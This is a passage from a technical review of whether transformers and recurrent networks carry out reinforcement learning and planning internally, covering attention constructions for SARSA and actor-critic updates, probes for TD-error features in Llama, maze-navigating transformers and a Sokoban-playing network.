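w ← w + (β/n) Σᵢ δᵢφ(sᵢ)

λ ← λ + (α/n) Σᵢ γⁱδᵢg(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The score function g(s, a) is the vector ψ(s, a) minus the average of ψ over all actions, weighted by their current probabilities. Moving λ along g(s, a) makes action a more likely. With two equally likely actions and one parameter for each, g for the left action is (0.5, −0.5). After one left move with a TD error of 1 and a step size of 0.2, λ changes from (0, 0) to (0.1, −0.1), and the probability of going left rises from 0.50 to about 0.55.

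### How one attention block computes the update

In *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, Liang and Lai give weights that make a single linear-attention block perform either update exactly. For SARSA, each column of the prompt describes one move with the features of the current state-action pair, the discounted features of the next pair, and the reward. A final column contains the number 1 and the current parameters w.

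The block compares the final column with each move. One weight matrix turns the contents of the final column into (−w, w, 1), so the attention score for move i is

−w·φᵢ + γw·φ′ᵢ + Rᵢ = δᵢ

The score is therefore the TD error. A second matrix takes αφᵢ from each move, and the block adds the score-weighted average of these vectors to w. The actor-critic version uses the same scores and also adds a weighted average of the discounted score functions to λ.

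Unlike the construction for value estimation, this one stores w explicitly and represents the TD errors only as attention scores. A probe of the activations could therefore find the TD errors in the value-estimation network but miss them in this one.

### Training by imitation

Liang and Lai trained such blocks to reproduce the SARSA update. For each task, they generated an environment with nine states, four actions, and random transitions and rewards. A policy based on the current w acted for 20 steps, they computed the correct SARSA update, and training reduced the squared difference between that update and the block's output. The next 20 steps started from the correctly updated w, so the block's errors did not affect its training data.

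They proved that this training converges if the block starts close enough to suitable weights. The loss then falls exponentially, provided that features and rewards are bounded, the parameters and recorded moves vary in enough directions to expose any error in the weights, and errors in the two weight matrices do not cancel each other out. The researchers estimated the relevant quantities for their own tasks and found that these conditions plausibly hold.

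However, the theorem covers only a tiny region of starting weights. With those estimates and the step size from the experiments, the starting weights must be within 0.0001 of weights that compute SARSA exactly. The experiments began with small random weights more than 4 away, so the theorem does not explain their success.

After 5,000 training tasks, the learned blocks of weights matched the construction with a cosine similarity of 1.000, where 1 means identical up to scale. This comparison covers only the blocks the construction uses. The others started at exactly zero, and nothing in training pushed them away from zero.

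Liang and Lai tested each network in 100 new environments, letting it update its own parameters 100 times for SARSA and 3,000 times for actor-critic. The table shows the average discounted return at the end.

| Training tasks | SARSA network | Actor-critic network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Teacher's exact update | 0.42 | 0.39 |

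After 500 tasks, the actor-critic weights already had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 to the construction, yet the network earned less than half the teacher's return. Cosine similarity ignores scale, so the network may have had the right structure but too small a step size. Small errors may also have built up over 3,000 updates.

The trained SARSA block also worked in a setting unlike its training tasks, a 3 × 3 grid with a cliff in the middle. After 100 updates, its policy reached the goal in an average of 4.56 steps, the same as the teacher's. The best possible policy takes 4.50 steps and random moves take 52.84. Training on versions of MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, again recovered the predicted weights, though it required 10,000 tasks.

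### Why softmax attention plateaus

Liang and Lai repeated the SARSA experiment with other kinds of attention. After 5,000 tasks, the model with one softmax head scored 0.110 and the model with two scored 0.136, while the linear attention model scored 0.404 and the teacher 0.403. More training did not help the model with one softmax head, which had scored 0.125 after 500 tasks.

The attention scores are probably the cause. In the construction, they are TD errors, which can be negative and whose size matters. If every TD error doubles, the update to w should double too. With softmax, one head can change which moves get the most weight, but it cannot directly represent the size of the total correction or reverse the sign for a single move.

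Results with ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero, support this explanation. One ReLU head loses every negative TD error, and it levelled off at 0.219. Two heads can recover the full score, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, and they reached 0.402. Softmax attention suits the modified update of weighted softmax TD, but it would need more heads to approximate the SARSA update and can't compute it exactly.

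### What the surrounding program does

The network in these experiments receives w and 20 moves, and it returns a new w. An ordinary program then computes the action values, applies the ε-greedy rule, acts for another 20 steps and writes the next prompt. In the SARSA version, the policy improves only because the program tends to choose actions with high estimates. If the program chose actions without using the estimates, the same network would only evaluate a fixed policy. The program's role matters for whether the network itself counts as an agent.

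The actor-critic network also changes the policy's parameters, but the program computes the score function for it. When Liang and Lai supplied only the features of the chosen action, the return stalled at about 0.32, even after 15,000 training tasks. The score function depends on the features of all the available actions, and the shortened prompt left most of them out. The network still learned the critic's update exactly, but it learned only a weak substitute for the actor's update.

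The result is also weaker evidence of emergence than the appearance of TD on Boyan's chain, because the block was trained to imitate SARSA's updates. Its loss penalises any update that differs from SARSA's, even an equally good one, whereas the outer loop on Boyan's chain scored only value estimates. The experiment therefore does not test what a network would learn from reward alone.

### Looking for TD errors in Llama

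Language models are not explicitly trained to do TD learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reported the first TD-like signals in such a model. The study tested Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three tasks presented as text.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, neither of which earned points. It then chose left or right again and received points. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each run. It scored clearly above chance and often found the best route. The 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

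The researchers fitted simple learning models to Llama's choices. Q-learning fitted best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better), compared with 2,864 for a "myopic" model that considers only the immediate reward. The myopic model cannot explain a preference in the first choice, because that choice never brings an immediate reward. But averaged over the 4,600 choices Llama made itself, Q-learning gave the actual choice a probability only about 3% higher, in relative terms, than the myopic model did.

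A third model, which repeats earlier actions, scored 5,745, worse than chance. This makes it a weak comparison, because a repetition model with an adjustable strength could always match chance with the strength set to zero. Demircan and colleagues suggest giving the Q-learning model a tendency to repeat actions.

To look inside Llama, they used its residual stream, the vector of 8,192 numbers that each token carries from layer to layer. They expected a TD signal to be spread over many of these numbers, so they trained sparse autoencoders to separate the vector into features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. An encoder turns the vector h into a list of features fₖ, setting negative ones to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ. Training minimises

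‖h − ĥ‖² + β(Σₖ fₖ)²

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises active features. The autoencoder therefore learns to describe each vector with few features, which researchers hope correspond to separate quantities. The team trained one autoencoder for each of Llama's 80 layers in each task. In the first task, each autoencoder had 16,384 possible features, but at most a few dozen of them varied.

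They then ran a Q-learning program on the record of Llama's play and looked for features in Llama that correlated with the program's TD errors. The record included games in which the rewards or routes changed halfway through, because such changes produce large errors. The best feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error, so the two share about a third of their variance. The TD error was averaged over the last four moves, a window they chose partly because it matched Llama's activations well. Because they chose both the feature and the window for their fit, the correlation looks somewhat stronger than it would in a fresh test.

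### Switching the features off

Before each choice, Demircan and colleagues set the TD feature to zero in the autoencoder and replaced the vector in layer 34 with the resulting reconstruction. Llama earned significantly less reward, and its choices looked less like Q-learning. Zeroing the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make its choices less like Q-learning. When they multiplied the TD feature by −10 instead, features in later layers matched Q-values and TD errors less closely.

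These interventions show that the TD feature affects Llama's play, but they are weaker evidence that it does so by acting as a TD error. The control was the feature least related to the TD error, so it may have had little to do with the task. A feature that tracked recent points or the progress of the game would have been a stricter control. Multiplying a feature by −10 also produces activations far outside the normal range, which could disrupt many computations at once.

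If the signal is a TD error, raising it after a move should increase that move's value, and lowering it should decrease it. The interventions damaged performance generally but did not show these targeted changes. The researchers also acknowledge that they do not know which circuits compute the signal or update the values.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues repeated most of the analyses on Google's Gemma-2-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B for the 2025 version of the paper. They report similar correlations in both models but no lesion experiments. Neither model played the first task as well as Llama, and the learning models fitted Gemma's and Qwen's choices less well than Llama's. TD-like features of similar strength can therefore occur in models that learn the task less successfully, so the correlations alone do not explain Llama's performance.

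### Could the features track something simpler?

Reward, surprise and TD error often change together, but not always. If an agent expects 5 points and receives 5, the reward signal is high but the TD error is zero. If it reaches a state that is better than expected but has not yet received a reward, the TD error is positive but the reward signal does not change. Surprise rises whether an outcome is better or worse than expected, while the TD error is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

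Llama's best feature in the first task also jumped when the routes changed, which is evidence against it tracking only reward. It could still be tracking surprise, because the researchers compared TD errors in that task with myopic errors, not with a general surprise signal. The autoencoder also makes the result harder to interpret because its features cannot be negative. A single feature can represent both positive and negative errors only by moving above and below a raised resting level.

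In the second task, Llama read a record of a Q-learning program moving through a 5 × 5 grid and predicted the program's next move, but did not choose actions itself. The program received a reward of −1 for each step until it reached the goal, where it received +1. Llama predicted better with the true rewards than with random ones, so it was using the rewards. Some of Llama's features had correlations of at least 0.75 with the program's TD errors. Setting four of them to zero, each in a different layer, made the predictions significantly worse, while doing the same to control features had very little effect.

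A reviewer suggested that Llama might look up the most rewarding episode and predict the same action in the same state. In the 5 × 5 grid, this look-up model and Llama made very similar predictions. Demircan and colleagues therefore tested a 7 × 7 grid with a new starting point in every episode. The look-up model's predictions fell to about chance, but Llama still learned to predict the moves, even in places where earlier episodes had never started. Llama's features also matched Q-values better than look-up values.

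This makes simple look-up unlikely, but a predictor could still succeed without any TD updates. The prompt gives the program's coordinates at every step, so the predictor could infer where the goal is and predict that the program will move towards it. Its estimate of the distance to the goal would correlate with Q-values, since states near the goal have higher values, and this method would also work from new starting points.

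### Learning a graph without rewards

The third task contained no rewards. Llama read a list of words produced by a random walk on a graph with 15 nodes in three clusters, and predicted the next word. TD learning can apply here too, if the agent estimates future visits instead of future reward. The successor representation M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ for an agent starting in s. Its TD error is

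δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)

where 1ₛ is a vector with a 1 for the current state and zeros elsewhere, s′ is now the next state, and M(s, ·) is the whole row of M for state s.

Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with two learners, one that built the successor representation by TD learning and one that counted how often each word followed each other word. The features matched the successor representation better than the counts (top correlations of 0.62 and 0.49), and matched the TD errors much better than the surprise of each step (0.60 and 0.18). Setting the best TD feature to zero cut Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The best possible accuracy is 25%, because every node has four neighbours.

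The comparison with surprise is the strongest evidence for TD in this task. The match with the successor representation is weaker evidence, because an agent can compute that representation from transition counts as M = (I − γT)⁻¹, where T is the matrix of transition probabilities. Llama could therefore represent long-range structure without learning it through TD errors. Accurate prediction doesn't require such structure either, since repeating a random earlier successor of the current word gives 25% accuracy.

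Later studies of similar tasks suggest other mechanisms. Park and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave Llama 3.1 8B random walks over familiar words arranged on grids and rings. As the context grew, the model's representations of the words took on the layout of the grid or ring. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced this effect but found that models often cannot use the new layout flexibly in other tasks.

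In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from two graphs. The model represented both graphs at once in separate directions of its activation space, which simple copying of earlier transitions would not explain. Patching activations in late layers almost completely transferred the preference for one graph. Shifting activations along the relevant direction moved the predictions as expected, while control shifts did not. The researchers conclude that the model both infers the graph structure and copies what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Neither process requires a TD error.

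Wording also affects a language model's choices. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave the levers of a bandit meaningful names. Suggestive names reduced exploration, which helped when the better lever had the better name and severely hurt performance when it did not. Negative rewards also led to much more exploration than equivalent positive ones. A Q-learner whose estimates start at zero would also explore more with negative rewards, because every lever it tries would look worse than the untried ones. But it would ignore the names, so a Q-learning model fitted to a single wording could miss much of what affects the choices.

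### Value signals in newer language models

*Reward Is Enough* (2025) reports signs of reward in the attention of Qwen3-32B. The model wrote a series of creative texts and received a score of 1 or 10 after each one. The attention of 597 of the 2,048 heads examined correlated with the scores, compared with about 100 expected by chance. Some heads attended more to high-scoring texts and others to low-scoring ones. The analysis did not test whether these heads respond to the difference between expected and actual reward.

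Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, searched for values and TD errors inside language models as the models solved problems, mostly in mathematics. They defined the value of a partly written solution as the probability that the model would go on to reach the correct answer. The prompts contained no rewards, so the study concerns how models judge their own progress rather than how they learn a task from reward.

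The researchers used TD learning to train a small network, or probe, to predict success from a language model's activations, then discarded the inputs with the smallest weights. The predictions stayed about as accurate with fewer than 1% of the inputs, which they named "value neurons". Training the probe by TD learning does not mean that the language model itself performs TD updates.

Before the model had written anything, the value neurons ranked problems it would solve above problems it would fail with an average accuracy of 67%, where chance is 50%. Ranking by question length alone gave 62%, so part of the signal may reflect how hard a problem looks. At the end of the answer, the value neurons' accuracy was mostly above 80%.

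Setting a selected 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers tested separately. With random neurons set to zero instead, accuracy was 74.6%. Zeroing the selected neurons in one layer changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 percentage points. This difference could mean that reasoning depends on value signals, but mathematical solutions are also much longer than factual answers, so small errors have more chances to accumulate.

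Xu and colleagues say an independent replication by Nell Watson improved their understanding of the results, and they describe the interventions as preliminary. Training the probe on different answers may change which neurons are selected, and some neurons may matter because their activations are unusually large.

The evidence for TD errors is weaker than the evidence for values. The researchers measured each paragraph's error by having the model finish the solution many times from before and after the paragraph, then comparing the success rates. Even among paragraphs that changed the estimated chance of success by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between their probe's predictions and the measured errors averaged only 0.28 across layers. It was 0.15 when they included changes as small as 0.1.

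The signal still helped the models choose between possible next paragraphs. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of the mathematics problems when they chose using the probe from the best layer, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random. But a probe that recognises good and bad steps would help in the same way whether or not the model computes a difference between two value estimates.

The value neurons do not seem to come from reinforcement learning. When a Qwen model was compared with a version of it further trained by reinforcement learning, about 44% of the top 1% of neurons were the same in both, compared with 1% expected by chance. Much of the signal was therefore already present after ordinary pretraining, which is consistent with text prediction alone producing the features in Llama.

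## What does a transformer compute when it learns to navigate new mazes?

Fang and Rajan trained a small transformer to find rewards in unfamiliar mazes and found that its computations did not match any textbook reinforcement-learning algorithm. In grids, the network seems to place states on a map and move toward the goal. In branching mazes, it seems to mark the route to the reward in its memory before it chooses a move. The experiments give fairly convincing evidence that the network does not trace out a path when it chooses a move. They do not rule out planning altogether, because marking a route in advance may be a form of planning.

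### The mazes and the agent's behaviour

The network had three layers and learned through decision pretraining. Its input consisted of memory tokens, which recorded earlier moves, and a query state.

The gridworlds were 5 × 5. The tree mazes had seven layers of states branching from a root. If every state above the bottom layer has two branches, the maze has 127 states, and a trip between two dead ends can take 12 moves.

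The network could identify a state only by its sensory code, a list of random numbers that changed from maze to maze. Its weights therefore could not store which code meant the top left corner, and it had to infer from the recorded moves which states were next to each other.

After finding the reward just once, the network earned close to the maximum return. The basic Q-learner that Fang and Rajan used for comparison learns more slowly. If all its values start at zero, the first trip to the reward changes only the value of the last move, the second trip also changes the value of the move before it, and on a six-move route the first move gains value only on the sixth trip. But a Q-learner that replayed the six moves in reverse order could update all of them after a single trip, so the network's fast learning does not rule out that it stores values.

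The network also found shortcuts. When a shorter route was available than the one in its record, it took the shortcut more than 60% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. Repeating remembered moves cannot explain this. The network could have searched through possible routes or inferred the maze's layout, but its choices alone do not show which.

### Looking for stored values

In the tree mazes, Fang and Rajan could decode the value of a state from the network's activations only near the reward. A network that made one TD update per layer, like those trained on Boyan's chain, would produce the same pattern. With three layers, it would have values only for states within three moves of the reward. But it would then have nothing to guide it from farther away, which is inconsistent with the trained network's near-maximum returns.

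In the gridworlds, the decoded values followed the straight-line distance to the goal, whereas true values depend on the number of moves. Suppose one goal is four squares to the right and another is two squares right and two up. Without walls, both are four moves away, so with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on arrival, the current state has a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, for either goal. But their straight-line distances are 4 and about 2.8. The decoder was therefore probably picking up map positions, which correlate with value.

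These results count against a stored value function, although a failure to decode one is not conclusive.

### Looking for a search at decision time

*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) distinguishes two styles of planning. In decision-time planning, the agent starts calculating when it has to act. It typically runs a model of the environment forward from its current state, compares the outcomes, picks an action and discards the calculations. In background planning, the agent uses its model earlier to improve stored estimates for many states. When it has to act, it only looks up the estimates for its current state.

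If a transformer planned a route at decision time, it should need the states between the query and the goal. To find a path from A through B and C to D, for example, it would have to use the recorded move from B to C. Fang and Rajan tested this in two ways.

Integrated gradients is a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output. It moves gradually from a baseline input x′ to the real input x and adds up the effect of each entry along the way:

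IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here F is the output, such as the score of the chosen action. The contributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), so they depend on the baseline x′. For example, if F = 2x₁ + x₂ and x₁ is 3, then x₁ contributes 6 when its baseline is 0 but only 2 when its baseline is 2.

The other test ablated attention to selected memory tokens. Both tests indicated that the network does not need the intermediate states to make its choice.

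The ablation is the better evidence because it changes the computation. A drop in performance would have been hard to interpret, but the network still chooses correctly, so it did not need the missing links. However, earlier layers could have copied information about the intermediate states into other memory tokens, and the query could then use it without attending to those states.

### Gridworlds: a map and an angle

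For the gridworlds, Fang and Rajan propose that the network works as follows:

1. It uses the recorded moves to give states positions on a two-dimensional map.
2. It computes the angle from the query state's position to the goal's position.
3. It chooses the move that best matches this angle.

Suppose the query state is at (1, 1) and the goal is at (4, 2). The goal is three squares to the right and one up, about 18° above the horizontal, so the agent moves right. From (2, 1) the angle is 27°, and it moves right again. From (3, 1) the angle is 45°, and right and up are equally good.

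This method needs only two positions, consistent with the finding that the intermediate states are unnecessary. It also explains the shortcuts, since the agent can compute the direction from one state to another without ever having walked between them. But the agent would get stuck wherever a wall blocked the direct path, so the method suits this family of tasks, not navigation in general.

Fang and Rajan attribute the network's representations to two processes. One is in-context structure learning, in which the activations for different states come to reflect the layout of the current maze. The other is cross-context alignment, in which matching places in different mazes get similar activations despite their different sensory codes. This alignment lets the later layers use the same fixed rule for computing angles in every grid.

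The evidence for the map and the angle comes mainly from decoding. Rotating the angle by 90° in the activations and seeing whether the agent turns too could directly test whether the angle controls the choice.

Causal evidence supports a similar map in a different network. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on written descriptions of walks through 4 × 4 grids. Each description alternated between made-up place names and compass directions. One model learned to predict random walks, and by layer 8 a linear probe could recover the places' coordinates from its activations with an R² of about 0.93.

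The researchers then set the activations of all earlier direction words to zero at the input to one layer at a time. The model had to complete loops of 4 to 12 moves. Its accuracy was close to zero when they erased the directions in early layers, but 100% at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the model had evidently combined the directions into positions and no longer needed the activations of the earlier direction words.

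Two other models learned to give the shortest path between two places, but neither formed a clear map, and both depended on the direction words in every layer. This makes the map in Fang and Rajan's network harder to explain, because that network also learned from optimal actions. One difference is that the shortest-path models first trained on walks that visited every place exactly once. But when Baumgartner and colleagues trained one of these models further on random walks, it generalised better and still used the same method. The networks also differ in size and in the form of their input, so we cannot tell from this comparison why only Fang and Rajan's network formed a clear map.

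### Tree mazes: tagging the route

Direction is of little use in a tree maze, where two dead ends can be close together on a drawing but many moves apart. For these mazes, Fang and Rajan propose another algorithm:

1. Before the query arrives, the network finds the route from the root to the reward and tags the memory tokens that lie on it.
2. When the query arrives, the network checks whether the query state has a tag.
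3. If it does, the network moves along the route towards the reward.
4. If it does not, the network moves to the parent, the neighbouring state one step closer to the root.

In a small example maze, the root A leads to B and C, B leads to D and E, and C leads to F and G. If the reward is at E, the tagged route is A, B, E.

| Query state | On the tagged route? | Move | Moves to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
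| A | yes | to B | 2 |
| B | yes | to E | 1 |
| C | no | to parent A | 3 |
| D | no | to parent B | 2 |
| F or G | no | to parent C | 4 |

These moves are always optimal because a tree has only one direct path between any two states. From a state off the route, the path to the reward leads up until it meets the route, so moving to the parent is correct until the agent reaches a tagged state or the reward.

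The algorithm also needs very little information, tagging at most seven states in a maze of 127, whereas a value function would need a value for every state. This could explain why values were hard to decode far from the reward. In the example, the algorithm treats D and F alike, although D is two moves from the reward and F is four.

Choosing a move is then trivial, and most of the computation goes into finding the route. This is difficult for a three-layer network because, if the last layer looks up the tag, only two layers are left to build a route of up to six moves. Following one link per layer would not be enough, so the network would have to join longer pieces of the route. If every token in a layer could join its piece to one on either side, two layers could cover nine moves.

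*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of joining in a six-layer network that was not a reinforcement learner. The network was given a prompt listing the connections in a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and learned to write out the path between them. On new trees, it got 99.7% of the paths entirely right.

The network starts from the goal and moves one level up the tree in each layer after the first. To test this, the researchers replaced the output of an attention layer with its output for a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level. If the layer only supplies that node, the swap should not affect performance. For paths of up to five moves, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

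For longer paths, the network also builds pieces of the route at tokens that hold no other useful information, then merges them at the final token. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the activations at these tokens with those from another tree, which had little or no effect on paths of up to five moves but a clear effect on longer ones.

These swaps test what the stored pieces do, but the evidence for the tags in Fang and Rajan's network again comes mainly from decoding. Their main analysis also covers only the best-performing of five networks trained from different random starting points. The other four may have learned something else, and the best network's algorithm may be unusually effective.

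### Why a memory token would compute something in advance

A tag on a memory token is useful only later, when a query arrives. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, explain how training can produce such computations. Let θᵢ be the weights as the network uses them at position i, and let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j. The gradient of the total loss is

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, with j ≥ i

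The terms with j > i favour computations at one position that reduce the loss at a later one. The researchers call the result pre-caching. In the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, the network computes features for its present prediction that also happen to be useful later.

When only the query has a label, memory tokens aren't trained to predict anything themselves. Anything useful they compute must help predict the query's label, so pre-caching is the natural explanation for the tags.

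Wu and colleagues demonstrated pre-caching in a two-layer transformer that read one random number x at a time. It usually had to repeat the number, but sometimes had to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. Computing each sine when its number arrives spreads out the work, although the result is useless at that position. Using probes, they found the sine of the current number after the first layer. They also trained other networks without the gradient terms that link different positions. These networks had losses of 0.97 to 1.26, compared with at most 0.096 for normally trained networks and 1.26 for always answering zero.

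Language models make a prediction at every token, and the evidence that they pre-cache is weaker. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, but more in a model with 2.8 billion parameters. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 2, pre-cached features contribute less to predicting future tokens than features that directly help predict the next token. Caching in a maze network is therefore not a reliable guide to what a language model does.

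### Does preparing a route count as planning?

Fang and Rajan's conclusion that the network does not use standard model-based planning is reasonable if planning means simulating moves from the current state. But the tagging algorithm does most of the computation that a planner would do, and does it earlier, by connecting moves that the agent may have made on different trips into a route from the reward back to the root.

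Tagging is much like background planning. The network computes its choices for many possible states in advance, then needs only a quick lookup when it reaches one. Alver and Precup also allow a model of the environment to be simply a store of past experience, which would include the memory tokens. Unlike background planning as they describe it, tagging does not improve value estimates. But they also describe planning more generally as taking a model and a policy and returning a policy that is better according to the model. Tagging arguably does this, since it turns a policy of moving to the parent into one that reaches the reward.

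The angle method is harder to classify as planning because it doesn't evaluate any route. *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments* (Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues, 2020) uses "planning" more broadly, for choosing actions based on predictions of events that the agent has not yet experienced. A shortcut through the grid could fit that definition, so the angle method might still qualify.

Ritter and colleagues also built a meta-trained agent that has to plan before its current state is available. The agent received a series of goals in an unfamiliar environment and stored every move in memory. At each step, an attention layer processed these memories together with the current goal, repeating this several times with the same weights. The network received the agent's current state only after the last repetition.

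To see what the repetitions computed, Ritter and colleagues trained decoders to estimate the distance from any state to the goal. After one repetition, the estimates were accurate only near the goal. The accurate region spread outwards with each further repetition, up to six, although the agent had trained with four. This pattern resembles value iteration, a standard planning algorithm that repeatedly updates the value of each state from the values of its neighbours.

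This evidence also comes from decoding, but performance experiments support it. On street maps of a part of Paris absent from its training data, the agent reached 28.7 goals per episode, while agents with a similar memory but no repeated attention reached at most 14.5. Agents trained with fewer repetitions also did worse. Information about the goal has already spread across the map when the current state arrives, so testing for a search only after that point would find none.

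## Do any of these agents search through possible plans?

The clearest evidence of search inside an agent trained without a planning algorithm comes from a recurrent network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network represents routes for the boxes in its hidden state, extends several of them at once and abandons those that run into walls. However, it does not learn new tasks from experience. Some recurrent agents that do learn new tasks also learn when to look ahead, but their designers built in the ability to simulate actions.

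In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) define a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. An agent can therefore have a plan without searching, for example if it only ever extends a single route.

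### One trial of the two-step task

An agent's choices rarely show whether it searched, as the two-step task illustrates. The agent chooses left or right, where left usually leads to a red place and right to a blue one. In the version that Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues used, each choice leads to its usual place 75% of the time. One place gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and which place is better changes from episode to episode.

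Suppose the agent has no idea which place is rich. It chooses left, an unusual transition takes it to blue, and it receives a reward. By Bayes' rule, the probability that blue is rich rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Two different computations could turn this belief into the next choice:

- **Looking ahead.** The expected payout is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 in blue and 0.18 in red. Going right is therefore worth 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.66, and going left is worth 0.34. The agent goes right.
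- **Following a habit.** The agent has a fixed rule that says to go right whenever blue is probably rich. It goes right without predicting where that will take it.

The two computations also agree after every other outcome. Only a simple model-free learner, which repeats rewarded choices and drops unrewarded ones, behaves differently:

| Outcome after going left | Simple model-free learner | Looking ahead | Belief plus habit |
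|---|---|---|---|
| Red, reward | left | left | left |
| Red, no reward | right | right | right |
| Blue, reward | left | right | right |
| Blue, no reward | right | left | left |

The trained agent's choices matched the pattern in the last two columns. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a 2018 model by Wang and colleagues that also showed model-based behaviour on this task. They used this result to argue that the brain's prefrontal cortex works like a recurrent meta-trained agent. Neither result shows whether the agents were looking ahead or following a habit.

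Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, had already simulated such habits. Their "latent-state" agent infers which place is more likely to give a reward and applies a fixed rule. In a version of the task where each choice led to its usual place 80% of the time, a model-based agent earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 59.4%. The latent-state agent did about as well as the model-based one. An even simpler agent, which reacts only to where the last trial ended and whether it was rewarded, also looked model-based when the researchers compared each choice with the one before.

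In the experiment by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, the transition probabilities were the same in every training episode. The outer loop could therefore store the right response to each belief in the weights as a habit, and the agent would earn no extra reward by working out the response again on every trial.

### Can a better behavioural test rule out habits?

More careful analysis removes some of the ambiguity. Researchers can identify the agent that reacts only to the last trial because earlier trials have no effect on its choices. Akam and colleagues could also tell the latent-state agent from their model-based agent by fitting both models to the choices. But their model-based agent learned the value of each place gradually, so the fit distinguished two ways of learning which place was rich. An agent that looked ahead using the same Bayesian belief as the latent-state agent would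 prefer the same option as that agent on every trial.

They also found that a simple model-free learner can appear to take transitions into account. When its values for the two options are far apart, it usually makes the right choice and will probably repeat it. Right choices more often lead to a reward after a usual transition or no reward after an unusual one. The learner therefore repeats its choice more often after these combinations, as if it were responding to them, although it ignores transitions. Correcting for whether the choice was right removed the effect.

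*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a stronger experimental design, in which the usual and unusual transitions occasionally swap. A fixed link between the rich place and the right choice then stops working, which makes the design a good control for animals that have learned one such link. But a meta-trained agent that had practised on many swaps could still infer the rich place and the current transitions, and store a habit for each of the four combinations. To find out whether the agent looks ahead, researchers have to examine how it gets from these inferences to a choice.

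### A network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The standard levels have four boxes and an 8 × 8 playing area. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there and the level is lost. Whether a first push is good may depend on moves dozens of steps later.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, to play this game. Its hidden state is a stack of grids aligned with the board. In the version that most later studies examined, each of three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. The layers are convolutional, which means that the new numbers at a square depend on a small area around it and that the same weights apply everywhere on the board. The three layers run three times before each move:

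sₜ = f(f(f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), xₜ), xₜ)

Here x is the encoded board, s is the hidden state, and f is one pass through the three layers, called a tick. The network performs nine layers of computation in sequence for each move and carries the hidden state over to the next move. It has no built-in model of the game or search procedure. Guez and colleagues trained it with a model-free actor-critic method.

After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels. In the same setup, an agent designed to simulate future moves solved 84%. Guez and colleagues looked for three behavioural signs of planning: success in a wide variety of situations, learning from limited data, and better performance with more time to think. To test the effect of thinking time, they made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board did not change, so the network received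 no new information, but it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler, fully connected LSTM did not improve.

The gain shows that the network does useful computation over several steps. A search could produce this gain, but so could a set of heuristics that takes several passes to settle.

### Reading the plan from the hidden state

Bush and colleagues looked for plans in the hidden state of a DRC network. They gave every square two labels, one for the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and one for the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". The labels depend on the agent's later moves, so a probe that predicts them must use information about the future.

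Probes that read only the activations at a single square did nearly as well as probes that also read its neighbours. The network therefore stores each intended move at the square where it will happen, and together these stored moves form a map of the plan.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained similar probes on another DRC network and tested them on hard levels. The F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the actual moves and makes few false predictions, was 86.4% for the directions of box moves and 72.3% for the directions of the agent's moves. The box probe could predict over 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

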